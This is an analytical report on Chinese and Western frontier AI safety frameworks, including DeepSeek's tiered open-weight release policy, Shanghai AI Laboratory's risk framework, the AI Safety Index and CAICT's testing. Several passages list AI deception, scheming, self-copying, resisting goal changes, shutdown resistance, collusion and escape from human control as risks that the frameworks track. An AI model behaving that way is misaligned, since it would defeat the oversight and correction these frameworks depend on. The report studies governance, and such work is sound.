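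The British and American institutes test companies' models. CnAISDA mainly represents China in international discussions, according to *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), although some of its members test models themselves. In 2025 it had no dedicated staff, budget or Chinese-language website. An official from China's economic planning agency said at the July conference that the government had supported CnAISDA's creation.

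Secrss (2025), a Chinese security news site, reprinted the new text in both languages. CnAISDA kept the first five commitments, rewrote the sixth, and added a seventh on international cooperation and AI education. In the 2024 version of the sixth, companies promised to study biases, discrimination and "uncontrollable elements" in agents and robots. In the 2025 version, they promise to assess how people might misuse AI in "frontier fields" and to prevent misuse in high-risk situations.

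The new sixth commitment brings the Chinese text closer to the Seoul commitments on misuse, but it doesn't specify the fields or the dangers, even though Yu Xiaohui, the head of CAICT, warned at the same session that advanced AI could help people misuse chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear technology. The revision also removed the only reference to AI that might be uncontrollable. As a result, the main collective promise of Chinese AI companies, in its 2025 Chinese version, no longer contains the word 可控 ("controllable"), the part of "safe and controllable" that most needs explaining.

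### A second round of promises or a work plan

AI Frontiers described the July text as a "second round of commitments" and found DeepSeek "conspicuously absent" from it. That would be an important retreat by a leading Chinese developer, but the description is disputed. According to the opposing account, the July text was only the AIIA's plan for follow-up work, no company had yet been asked to sign it, and DeepSeek and other large companies had just disclosed how they were carrying out the original commitments.

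The published documents mostly support the second account. In the text that Secrss reprinted, the members of CnAISDA, which are universities, laboratories and think tanks, launch the commitments. The text lists no companies. CAICT said it would use disclosure and testing to work with the companies that had signed. Concordia AI reported that five companies had joined "the original group of 17", which includes DeepSeek, and didn't mention any company leaving.

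But "work plan" isn't quite right either, because the text is written as a set of promises. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2025) also write in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* that the five new companies signed the updated version. It is unclear whether the original 17 ever agreed to the rewritten sixth commitment or the new seventh, so DeepSeek's absence is poor evidence that it had withdrawn from anything.

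The AIIA has since led a separate set of agent safety commitments, which 13 Chinese companies signed, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. When the open-source agent OpenClaw became popular in China, the alliance began collecting good practices from cloud providers and testing security. This work on agents may partly explain why they disappeared from the general commitments in 2025.

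### The Shanghai AI Laboratory framework

The closest Chinese equivalent to a Western frontier safety framework came from researchers rather than a large company. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework with Concordia AI in July 2025 as a model for developers to follow. Version 2.0 came out in July 2026.

The laboratory openly borrowed from Western practice. In 2024 its director, Zhou Bowen, proposed an "AI-45° law", under which safety should improve in step with ability, following a 45-degree line on a graph. The proposal included red lines for extreme dangers and "yellow lines" to warn of them early. According to *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024), the yellow lines were meant to "complement and extend" existing approaches such as Anthropic's.

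Version 1.0 covers seven areas of risk:

- cyberattacks
- biological and chemical dangers
- persuasion and manipulation
- AI that carries out AI research without control
- deception and scheming by models
- models that copy themselves
- collusion between AI systems

A model is in the green, yellow or red zone for each risk. A developer may release a model below the yellow line with ordinary precautions, but needs stronger safeguards and special authorisation for one above it. Crossing a red line can lead to limits on release or further development. One red line in biology, for example, is lowering the barriers to obtaining and spreading harmful agents. Developers look for early signs of this by testing models' biological knowledge and laboratory skills. The laboratory's own report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), applied the scheme to 18 models and placed none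 in the red zone.

Version 2.0 has red lines for cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, large-scale manipulation and loss of control. Three of its main safeguards for the yellow zone are identity checks on users, limits on what they can ask and receive, and oversight of where people deploy the model. All three depend on the developer running the model on its own servers, so they don't work once the developer has published the weights.

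### A version for open weights

Zhipu, now called Z.AI, worked with Concordia AI on this problem. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (November 2026), Tse, Galeev and colleagues keep the red and yellow lines of version 2.0 but argue that an open model should count as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one. Safeguards can keep users from accessing a closed model's dangerous skills. Once the weights are public, anyone with enough expertise can remove the safeguards through further training and share the result with people who could not have done it themselves.

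Before release, developers should therefore test their model by retraining it to be as harmful as possible and seeing what it can then do. They should also compare it with existing tools, because one more release adds little danger if other models already offer the same ability cheaply. Tse and colleagues recognise that this comparison can miss how small increases in danger add up to a large one, even if each release looks acceptable.

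The decision then depends on the zone. A developer can release a green model in full, provided that altered versions would also be acceptably safe. A yellow model needs a restricted or gradual release, for instance to vetted researchers first. The developer should suspend the release of a red model. These rules are much closer to the Seoul commitments than the AIIA's "appropriate" measures for open source are. They are also more useful than the Seoul text for a company that publishes its weights, because they account for the company's inability to reverse that decision.

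Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their list of risks that open release makes worse, because they see no substantial evidence that open release increases this risk. The omission is hard to justify, since they also say that a developer can't retract an open model or ensure that everyone installs a fix, and a developer would want to do both if a model began to act against its users' instructions. The omission is only partial, because the red lines adopted from version 2.0 still cover loss of control.

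When Zhipu launched GLM-5.3 in August 2026, it released the model gradually, citing the risk of misuse. Vetted security partners evaluated it first, wider access followed, and Zhipu published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. This is better evidence of convergence than any shared wording, because the company accepted a delay.

There is less evidence of wider adoption. The open-weight framework consists of recommendations and doesn't commit Zhipu to following them next time. Even so, it appears to be the closest any of the three Chinese signatories has come to a Seoul safety framework, 21 months after the deadline. According to a Tsinghua University web page about the laboratory's test report, by Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025), unnamed international AI safety institutions have adopted it. DeepSeek introduced its own policy in December 2026.

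### Why the texts are alike

Borrowing is the best-documented explanation for the similarities. The AIIA text repeats phrases from the Seoul commitments, CAICT sent companies to read OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks, and the Shanghai researchers named Anthropic's policy as a starting point and used Inspect, the British safety institute's testing software. A borrowed promise can still be sincere. Western developers have copied one another too, and a company that adopts a good test benefits from it wherever the idea came from.

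A wish for acceptance abroad also played a part. In the Chinese preamble of July 2025, promises of self-discipline are the key to gaining 社会信任, the trust of society, while the official English version has "the trust of the international community". Singer and colleagues think the government backed CnAISDA mainly because it wanted a place in global discussions. Singer saw this as part of a pattern, since China had announced its own Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before signing the Bletchley Declaration, an international statement on AI safety, in November 2023. Having a Chinese text first makes a foreign idea easier to accept at home.

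The two sides may also fear the same things. Some Chinese experts clearly worry about catastrophic risks. In 2025 the computer scientist Andrew Yao and other Chinese researchers joined Western colleagues in warning that future systems might deceive humans and escape their control. The Shanghai framework reflects this worry and covers deception and self-copying in detail. The AIIA commitments reflect it much less and do not name the dangers, so the convergence is stronger among researchers than among the companies that build most of China's models.

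Zhang, Kodama and colleagues suggest that Chinese law could close the gap through the country's emergency response system, which has four phases: prevention, monitoring, response and recovery. They argue that a frontier safety framework would fit the first two, because the company decides on its safeguards in advance and then tests for signs of danger. The national emergency plan already lists AI among the risks to monitor, alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. But their proposal depends on regulators requiring such frameworks, and they acknowledge that current rules mainly address content and security, not catastrophe.

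Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) was more doubtful. It reported from the Shanghai conference in July that the authorities still cared mostly about politically sensitive content, and that proposals about AI escaping human control were unlikely to make much progress. It was more optimistic about cooperation against people who misuse AI for cyberattacks or biological and chemical weapons. TC260's warnings two months later about models that resist shutdown suggest that officials were more willing to discuss loss of control than the report predicted. The forecast has held up better on actual requirements, since TC260 didn't tell companies to set a threshold for withholding a model.

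## Rules for releasing a model: DeepSeek's policy and Western safety frameworks

DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company that gives away the weights of its models, set a threshold of this kind for itself on 3 December 2026. That evening it posted a 12-page summary of its policy on systemic AI risks in the transparency section of its website, explaining for the first time when it would refuse to release a model's weights. The fullest press account is by 程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*.

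The summary may not have stayed up for long. On 4 December, 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026) reported that the file had disappeared from the site, and showed screenshots of the page from both days. It gave no reason, and other outlets that covered the policy did not mention a removal. DeepSeek may have been correcting the text or having second thoughts. Removing a summary of an internal policy wouldn't necessarily cancel the rules, but it would make it harder to hold the company to them.

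### The four risks

DeepSeek assesses its models for four risks:

- cyberattacks, meaning the ability to carry out attacks on a large scale
- chemical and biological harm, by making weapons easier to design, develop, obtain, release, spread or use
- harmful manipulation, by persuading or deceiving large numbers of people or a few very influential decision-makers
- loss of control

The behaviours DeepSeek lists under loss of control include copying or improving itself, deceiving people, resisting changes to its goals, seeking power, and building other AI systems on its own, according to *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”* (赵, 2026). No Chinese company's ethics principles had described so exactly what a "controllable" model must not do. Control here means human control over a machine. The policy does not list political answers, which the state's filing tests cover, as a separate risk, though a broad reading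 of "harmful manipulation" could include some political speech.

For each risk, testers ask in order what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available safeguards can reduce the danger to an acceptable level. 刘 (2026) explains in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* that DeepSeek asks the second question because a model able to deceive people may have no tendency to do so. This distinction is useful for a model on DeepSeek's own servers. It is less reassuring for open weights, because anyone who obtains them can retrain the model to develop that tendency.

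DeepSeek then estimates how likely and how severe each harm is. 程 reports that the company also records the uncertainty and its sources, and the model's marginal and cumulative contributions to the danger. Recording the cumulative contribution addresses the problem of many small additions to the danger, which Zhipu and Concordia AI had raised in their open-weight framework a month earlier.

### Separate decisions for online service and open weights

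DeepSeek assesses its online service and its open weights separately, because people who download the weights don't get the filters on its servers. Approval for one does not carry over to the other, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026).

Before publishing any weights, DeepSeek must test the model for all four risks with the service filters turned off. This matters because people who download the model to run on their own computers do not receive those filters.

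The test may still understate the harm a downloader could do, because it leaves in place the refusals that DeepSeek trained into the model. Press accounts of the policy don't mention the harmful retraining that Zhipu and Concordia AI recommend before testing. A model could therefore pass because it refuses dangerous requests, even if a little retraining could remove those refusals.

### The three tiers

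DeepSeek places each model in one of three tiers by comparing it with the strongest rival models that anyone can download and with the world's leading closed models, which companies offer only through interfaces they control.

| Tier | How the model compares on a given risk | Condition for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Weaker than the strongest open-weight model | The usual safety assessment |
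| L2 | Equal to or stronger than the best open-weight model, but behind the closed frontier | Red-line analysis, strict safeguards, tests without filters, and approval by the ethics committee |
| L3 | Equal to or stronger than the leading closed models | No release unless red-line analysis shows a documented safety margin; committee approval |

DeepSeek sets the tier separately for each risk and ignores overall rankings, as TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) notes. A model could therefore be L3 for cyberattacks and L1 for biology. This is sensible because a model with mediocre average scores might still be very good at one dangerous task.

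At L2, DeepSeek must favor safeguards that still work after release. These could include removing dangerous material from the training data, but not a filter on the company's website. DeepSeek must also consider releasing the model in stages, but doesn't have to.

At L3, DeepSeek withholds the weights by default. To release them, it must show that the remaining risk is comfortably below its red lines, which it takes from version 2.0 of the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI framework. According to 观察者网, the red lines are of five kinds and cover the four risks. The analysis considers where people would deploy the model, where the threat would come from, and which of the model's abilities would make the harm possible.

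DeepSeek does not say how wide the safety margin must be. ChinaTechNews reports that the company relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits, and does not promise to publish its full analysis for top-tier models. 程 also considers measuring the margin an unsolved problem. Two careful experts could therefore disagree about whether to release the same L3 model.

If DeepSeek finds the remaining risk unacceptable, it will not release the model. It can then pause, switch to another version, or remove the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026). On paper, DeepSeek has a rule that can stop a release, which Baidu's "highest principle" never provided.

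### Who approves a release and what the public learns

The decision rests mainly with a new AI ethics committee of at least seven people, including a chair and two vice-chairs. Its members come from management and the security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* confirms that releasing open weights in L2 or L3 requires the committee's approval. The committee also reviews major changes to the policy and receives reports on risk assessments and serious incidents.

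All of these members work for DeepSeek, and several would probably benefit from a quick release. The committee can invite outside experts when necessary, but nothing in the reports indicates that those experts can vote. ChinaTechNews says that DeepSeek also requires its safety evaluation teams to be independent of the teams that manage releases. This would help, but the rule needs confirmation because no other outlet reports it and ChinaTechNews wrongly places the company in Beijing.

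The public will learn about each decision mainly from the model card, which DeepSeek promises to publish with every general-purpose model. The card must describe the model's design, training data, licence, intended uses and known limits. It must also state that DeepSeek has assessed the model under the policy, name the risks covered, summarise the results (including any from outside evaluators) and give the reasons for release.

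Outsiders could at least check whether a model's card includes that statement, and compare DeepSeek's reasons with the results of their own tests. They would have more trouble checking a decision to withhold a model, because an unreleased model has no card. They also couldn't tell from a summary alone whether DeepSeek had put a model in the right tier.

DeepSeek also says that its licence and terms of use will cover the harms it has identified. But it usually chooses the MIT licence, which lets people use, change and sell the licensed material for almost any purpose. The company would need separate terms or a different licence to forbid uses such as cyberattacks, and a criminal running the model privately would still have little reason to obey.

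### The OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind frameworks

The three leading American developers have had such frameworks for longer and have revised them several times. The terms below come from OpenAI's April 2025 version, Google DeepMind's from September 2025 and Anthropic's from February 2026.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In each, a model reaches the "High" threshold if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and the "Critical" threshold if it could create new ones. Severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

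OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards in place before it releases a model rated High. A model rated Critical also needs sufficient safeguards during development, and OpenAI promises to halt further development until it has specified them. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. Senior management decides, and a board committee can reverse the decision.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels" for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and the automation of AI research. Its approach to models that might undermine human control is more exploratory. The company runs early-warning tests to detect when a model is approaching one of these levels. Before it releases a model that has reached one, staff must write a safety case (a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable), and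 an internal governance body must approve that case.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was long the best-known promise to stop. In earlier versions, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models beyond certain thresholds without the required safeguards. It changed this in February 2026 with version 3.0. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

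Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy mainly covers chemical and biological weapons, AI systems in a position to carry out serious sabotage, and AI that could automate research in important fields. Anthropic promises to publish regular risk reports and have outsiders review them in some circumstances. These reports will probably give the public more information than DeepSeek's model cards, but the new promise binds Anthropic less firmly than its old one did.

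| | DeepSeek | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version | December 2026 | April 2025 | September 2025 | February 2026 |
| Main risks | Cyberattacks; chemical and biological harm; manipulation; loss of control | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; self-improvement | Weapons of mass destruction; cyberattacks; manipulation; AI research; loss of control | Chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by AI; automated research |
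| Threshold | Comparison with open and closed rivals, then red lines | High and Critical abilities | Critical capability levels | Descriptions of dangerous abilities |
| Effect | May withhold weights | Safeguards before release, or during development if Critical | Approved safety case before release | Safeguards and published risk reports; stronger measures recommended for the industry |
| Who decides | Internal ethics committee | Management, overseen by the board | Internal governance bodies | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
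| Outside review | Experts invited when necessary; outside results summarised | Third-party tests when OpenAI thinks them warranted | May inform governments of serious unmitigated risks | Outside review of some risk reports |
| Allowance for rivals | Built into the tiers | May relax safeguards, under conditions | Adoption may depend on what others do | Some measures depend on the rest of the industry |

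DeepSeek's list of risks is as broad as any of the American companies' lists and is most like Google DeepMind's. It also deals directly with open weights, which matter less to the American companies because they offer their strongest models only through their own services. But no outside expert can block a release at any of the four companies.

### An invented example

Suppose a developer has trained a model called X. On an imaginary test of cyberattack skills, X scores 82, the best closed model 80 and the best open-weight model 50. X is weaker than the best open-weight model on the other three risks. This example is simplified, since neither DeepSeek nor OpenAI decides by a single score like this.

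If the developer were DeepSeek, X would be L3 for cyberattacks and L1 for everything else. DeepSeek could still offer it online if its filters and monitoring made the risk acceptable. To decide separately whether to release the weights, the company would test X with the filters off and compare the results with its red lines. If X could find and exploit serious flaws in widely used software with little human help, DeepSeek would probably find no safety margin and would have to keep the weights private.

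DeepSeek could also try to remove the dangerous skill. If the new version scored 60, it would be L2, and the committee could approve it after a red-line analysis. But if someone could restore the old score with a week of retraining, releasing the new version would be almost as dangerous as releasing the original. A good committee would ask for a test of whether retraining restores the skill, though the policy doesn't appear to require one.

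OpenAI would first ask what X can do, not how it ranks against other models. X would count as High if it could automate either attacks on reasonably well-defended targets from start to finish or the discovery and exploitation of serious flaws. It can do the second, so it would count as High. OpenAI could release it online once the Safety Advisory Group had reviewed the safeguards and management had approved them. Releasing the weights would be much harder to justify, because most of those safeguards would no longer work.

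In this case the two companies reach similar decisions. They would differ if X's rank and its danger did not match.

| | X is below OpenAI's High threshold | X is at or above the High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| X is weaker than the best open model | Both companies can release it after ordinary checks | DeepSeek treats it as L1; OpenAI requires High safeguards |
| X matches the best closed model | DeepSeek treats it as L3; OpenAI requires no High safeguards | Both companies restrict it |

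The top-right case is the most worrying, because a dangerous model gets DeepSeek's lightest treatment when someone else has already released a stronger one. In the bottom-left case, DeepSeek is the more cautious company, since it examines a leading model closely even if no model is very dangerous yet.

### How rivals change the thresholds

Now suppose DeepSeek keeps X private, and six months later another company publishes the weights of a model that scores 85. X hasn't changed, but it drops from L3 to L1 for cyberattacks. DeepSeek could then publish X after the usual assessment, without a red-line analysis or the committee's approval.

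There is a reasonable argument for this. An attacker who can already download the stronger model gains little from X, while hospitals and small companies might gain another tool to find flaws in their own systems. If DeepSeek held X back, it would lose users to its rival without making anyone much safer.

But the argument works only if the rival's release has already done all the harm that X could do. X might be cheaper to run, easier to retrain, or better at one kind of attack that the test missed. Ten such models could also make a dangerous skill much more widely available than one would. DeepSeek could catch this problem through its record of cumulative risk, and it can refuse a release at any tier if it finds the risk unacceptable. However, the reported rules for L1 don't require DeepSeek to compare the model with its red lines.

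This lets the least careful developer in the world decide when DeepSeek stops applying its strictest checks. A model's tier will tend to fall over time and rarely rise, because nobody can recall published weights and the leading closed models keep improving. For example, a model that is L3 today could be L2 next spring and L1 by the autumn.

Relative tiers also have advantages. DeepSeek doesn't have to predict the exact test scores at which a model becomes dangerous, which no developer knows how to do well. The tiers don't go out of date when models improve. They put the heaviest burden on the developer at the front of the field, whose release would add the most new danger. DeepSeek's newest models would face a red-line analysis as long as they matched the best open models.

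For the same reason, L3 may rarely apply. As long as DeepSeek's models are behind the best closed ones, most of its important decisions will fall under L2, where the committee can approve a release. The quality of the L2 analysis will probably matter more than the promise to withhold weights, which has attracted the most attention.

#### Western allowances for rivals

A fixed threshold stays the same when a competitor releases a stronger model, so OpenAI's definition of High would still apply to X after the rival's release. But OpenAI reserves the right to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risk has changed, publicly announce the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to keep its own safeguards more protective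 than the other developer's.

Anthropic's 2025 policy had a similar exception. If a rival passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards and created a serious risk for the world, Anthropic might lower its own requirements, since doing so would add little to the danger. Version 3.0 of the policy goes further by making some of the strongest measures recommendations for the whole industry. Google DeepMind has likewise warned that whether it adopts some protections may depend on whether other developers do.

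OpenAI has also compared its models with rivals' in practice. Before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, it retrained the larger one to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, and concluded that even this version didn't reach High. It also asked whether the release would significantly advance the biological abilities of open models, and found that existing ones, including Chinese models, already performed at or near the same level on most of its tests. This comparison is very similar to the reasoning behind DeepSeek's tiers.

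All four companies therefore take rivals into account to some extent. They differ mainly in how visible any relaxation of safeguards would be. OpenAI would have to announce and explain it. At DeepSeek, the tier would fall automatically, and the public might learn of it only from the next model card, if the card gave the tier.

#### Rewriting a fixed threshold

A company that sets its own threshold can change it. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk in April 2025, though it said it would handle it through other policies. Five months later Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework, so not all revisions loosen the rules. Anthropic's change in 2026 was more serious because it weakened the promise to stop just as the company's models were becoming more capable.

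A company may have good reasons to rewrite a threshold, such as finding that its old test was too easy or that a danger it had worried about isn't realistic. But outsiders need to see both versions to judge the change. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all published their revisions, so critics could compare them line by line. DeepSeek's rules are relative and also open to revision, but its public summary may have disappeared after a day.

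### When safety has delayed a model

OpenAI provides the clearest reported case of a safety standard stopping work. 刘 reports that in a post on 18 November 2026, the company described how it manages risk from training to release and said it had paused training an internal model to meet its safety standards. 刘 doesn't say how long the pause lasted, which standard the model had failed to meet, or whether that standard came from the Preparedness Framework. The pause is still stronger evidence than a written promise because OpenAI gave up training time.

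Anthropic postponed the initial training of its next model from November 2026 to January 2027 to have more time to improve its safeguards. Both 刘 and 观察者网 report this, but neither links the delay to a threshold in the Responsible Scaling Policy. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a "speed limit" on AI's role in developing its successors, but this was a proposal for future rules and can't explain a delay under the existing ones.

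The reports differ on the timing. 程 writes that both companies announced a slowdown on Tuesday 1 December to strengthen alignment and the security of their weights. OpenAI may have made a second announcement that week, or 程 may have been referring to the pause OpenAI disclosed in November.

Two earlier cases show how hard it is to tell whether a company is following a rule or making a judgement. In July 2025 OpenAI delayed the release of gpt-oss. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company needed more time for safety tests because it could not take the weights back once they were released. The models came out the next month. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic said its Responsible Scaling Policy had not required the restriction.

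The Mythos case is good evidence that a company will sometimes hold back a valuable product for safety reasons. But it offers weak support for the framework, because Anthropic had no formal threshold for the danger it acted on. Without such a threshold, a company could release the next model that poses the same danger and still comply with its own rules.

DeepSeek's rule is too new to have a track record. The company had commissioned Concordia AI to evaluate one of its models, and the evaluation was published on 25 November, but that model was already in use. The rule's first real test will come when DeepSeek's own committee places a strong new model in L2 or L3.

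### What other Chinese companies have done

According to 观察者网, Alibaba and Tencent recently announced that they would reduce the cyberattack abilities of their advanced models to lower the risk of publishing the weights. Because they are changing the models instead of delaying them, users still get new releases and the companies avoid a direct conflict between safety and openness.

The method has two weaknesses. Attack and defence skills overlap a good deal, so a model that can't find flaws is less useful to the people who repair them. Users may also be able to restore the missing ability with further training. The report gives no threshold for either company, and no details of how much ability they will remove or who will check the result. Unless the companies publish these details, outsiders can't tell whether the measure would ever stop a release.

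Zhipu has done more than DeepSeek in practice, because it delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 in August, although DeepSeek's written position goes further by describing the rules as its own policy.

MiniMax and Moonshot do not appear to have published comparable rules, although MiniMax promised some when it joined the Seoul commitments. TechNode listed the launch of MiniMax's new flagship model, M4, on 4 December 2026, the day after DeepSeek posted its policy. Moonshot's Kimi models have been among the strongest open-weight models. If one of them becomes the best open-weight model on a particular risk, DeepSeek will be able to release its own models without a red-line analysis as long as they stay below that model's level.

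## Whether Chinese companies test their models and publish the results

A rule like DeepSeek's depends on good tests, and outsiders can judge those tests only if companies publish the results or let others test their models. Sceptics doubt that Chinese companies do much of this. After the Shanghai conference in July 2026, Asia Society reported that leading Chinese laboratories generally treated safety as a legal requirement rather than a research priority. In October, the American research firm SemiAnalysis reported that China's main developers had published safety results for 3.6% of their models.

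That number measures what Chinese companies publish, and they test more than they publish. But most of their known tests cover forbidden content and ordinary product safety. Evidence on dangerous abilities was very limited until the autumn of 2026.

### The SemiAnalysis count

SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models released between 2021 and 15 September 2026 by nine companies: Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu, MiniMax and StepFun. It counted only safety-evaluation results that the companies had published and that it could match to a specific model. The 43 summaries of common practices that CAICT and the AIIA put online in July 2025 would not meet that standard.

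The totals in the table are from China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), which relays a Reuters report. The two middle rows are calculated by subtraction.

| What the company published | Releases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A result for the model, at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| A result for the model, but only later | 22 | 2.6% |
| Some safety disclosure, but no result for the model | 13 | 1.5% |
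| No safety disclosure found | 813 | 94.9% |

The top row matters most to users, because a hospital choosing a model the week it is released can't use test results published six months later.

The count has serious limits. The nine companies released 857 models in less than six years, or about 95 each, far more than the number of flagship models any of them has launched. The total must therefore include many smaller models and variants, which add little new danger. A company that reports thorough tests of its flagship but releases nine small variants without reports scores 10%. The period also starts in 2021, before most developers anywhere published safety reports, so the average is a poor guide to what companies do now.

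A company that publishes no test results may still have tested its models in private, as China Economic Review notes. In many cases it must have, because a public chatbot has to pass the content tests for filing before launch. Those results go to the regulator and are almost never made public.

There appears to be no comparable count for Western developers, so their figure is unknown, though it would be below 100%. In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, on the grounds that it wasn't a frontier model, and Google published the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro some weeks after people had started using the model. Critics noticed both cases because they expected a report at launch, which until recently was unusual for Chinese models.

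### The AI Safety Index

The best available comparison of Chinese and Western companies is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. The institute is an American non-profit that campaigns against large-scale risks from AI. Its staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, using public documents and a survey, and sorted it into 37 indicators in six domains. Seven outside experts graded each company in each domain against an absolute standard, and the institute averaged their grades. One of the experts was Yi Zeng, who led the drafting of the Beijing AI principles in 2019.

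Scores use the American grade-point scale, where an A is 4.0 and an F is 0. The table omits two of the six domains, governance and existential safety.

| Company | Overall | Score | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C+ | C | C | B- |
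| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | D- | C- | D+ |
| Zhipu (Z.AI) | D- | 0.88 | F | C- | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | F | C- | D- | D |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D- | F | D | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | D- | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F | F | D- |

The risk-assessment column is the most relevant to testing, because the panel graded it on companies' actions, ignoring their promises. Its indicators include whether a company runs dangerous-capability evaluations, whether it tries hard enough to bring out a model's full ability, whether it tests if people do a dangerous task better with the model's help, and whether outsiders test the model before release. All three Chinese companies failed, as did the French company Mistral, which came last overall.

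Zhipu and Alibaba did much better on current harms, where their C- grades put them ahead of Meta and not far behind OpenAI. This domain draws partly on public benchmarks, which researchers can run without the company's help. The two companies look fairly normal when outsiders can measure a model's ordinary behaviour, but the panel found almost no evidence of the companies' own tests for severe dangers.

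#### Credit for obeying Chinese law

The panel wrote that the three Chinese companies' ratings mostly reflected China's regulatory environment rather than the companies' own leadership on safety. For example, one indicator is watermarking, and Chinese law has required labels on AI-generated content since September 2025, so a company can do well on that indicator by complying with the law.

A label that helps someone recognise a fake video is just as useful if the law requires it. But whether a company acts voluntarily matters for predicting what it will do where the law has no requirement, as with the severe risks that the filing tests leave out. The panel called a strategy of leaving existential safety entirely to the government "complete passivity". It credited Zhipu with being more open than its Chinese peers and doing some safety research of its own, and Alibaba with disclosing more than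 its peers about its models' tendency to misbehave. It listed no progress for DeepSeek.

#### Weaknesses of the Index

Some of the indicators favour Western companies. Five of the ten on information sharing cover voluntary commitments: the G7's reporting process, the European Union's code of practice, the Seoul commitments, the institute's own survey, and the institute's October 2025 statement on superintelligence. The AIIA commitments, which all three Chinese companies signed, aren't included, so a Chinese company could keep all its domestic commitments without improving its score for information sharing.

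This can't explain the failing grades for risk assessment, which is a separate domain. Some of the gap in that domain may still reflect a lack of evidence rather than a lack of testing, since DeepSeek and Alibaba did not return the survey. But Zhipu returned it and also failed.

The grades are also already out of date. When the panel met, none of the three companies had published a framework. Since then, Zhipu has co-written one for open weights and delayed a release, and DeepSeek has produced its policy. The Index does not cover Tencent, Moonshot, MiniMax, ByteDance or Baidu.

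The Chinese scores have risen a little over a longer period. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) gave Zhipu 0.62 and DeepSeek 0.37 in July 2025. Both reached a D that December, when the institute thought recent steps by some lower-ranked companies might help close the gap with the top three. Both had slipped by July 2026. By then the institute had added indicators on military use and major safety incidents, so small changes in score mean little.

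The 2026 panel found that four Western companies, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, had weakened or dropped pledges to pause development unilaterally if they neared a red line. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had replaced it. The three leaders test and publish more than any other company, but they now promise less about how they will act on the results.

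### What CAICT tests

CAICT runs China's most regular public testing programme. It launched an AI safety benchmark in April 2024 and works with the AIIA to recruit companies. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, an issue of Jeff Ding's newsletter of translations from Chinese, describes the latest round. Companies register their products, and CAICT tests them in June and July, then issues certificates and publishes results. The five categories include the safety of coding models, AI smartphones and the platforms on which developers build models.

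In 2025 the state institute CAICT tested 15 leading Chinese coding models: nine from Alibaba's Qwen series, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. It rated two as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as "controllable risk", apparently the best class. CAICT was therefore willing to rate 11 of the 15 as medium or high risk, but, as ChinAI points out, it anonymised most of the results in its November 2025 report. A bank choosing a model would have trouble finding out which two were rated high risk.

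In the same report, one Chinese reasoning model's rate of harmful output rose by 200%, or tripled, when testers tried to talk it into producing harmful content. Without the model's name or the starting rate, it is hard to judge how serious this is. A rise from 1% to 3% would be a minor problem, but a rise from 30% to 90% would mean that the safeguards had failed.

In one joint test, CAICT and Ant did name the model, DeepSeek-R1. They found that 6% of its reasoning processes touched on sensitive categories, which they called a new kind of content-security risk. R1 shows users its reasoning before it answers, so a filter that checks only the final answer would miss this sensitive content. The finding is technical, but the concern behind it is again what the model may say.

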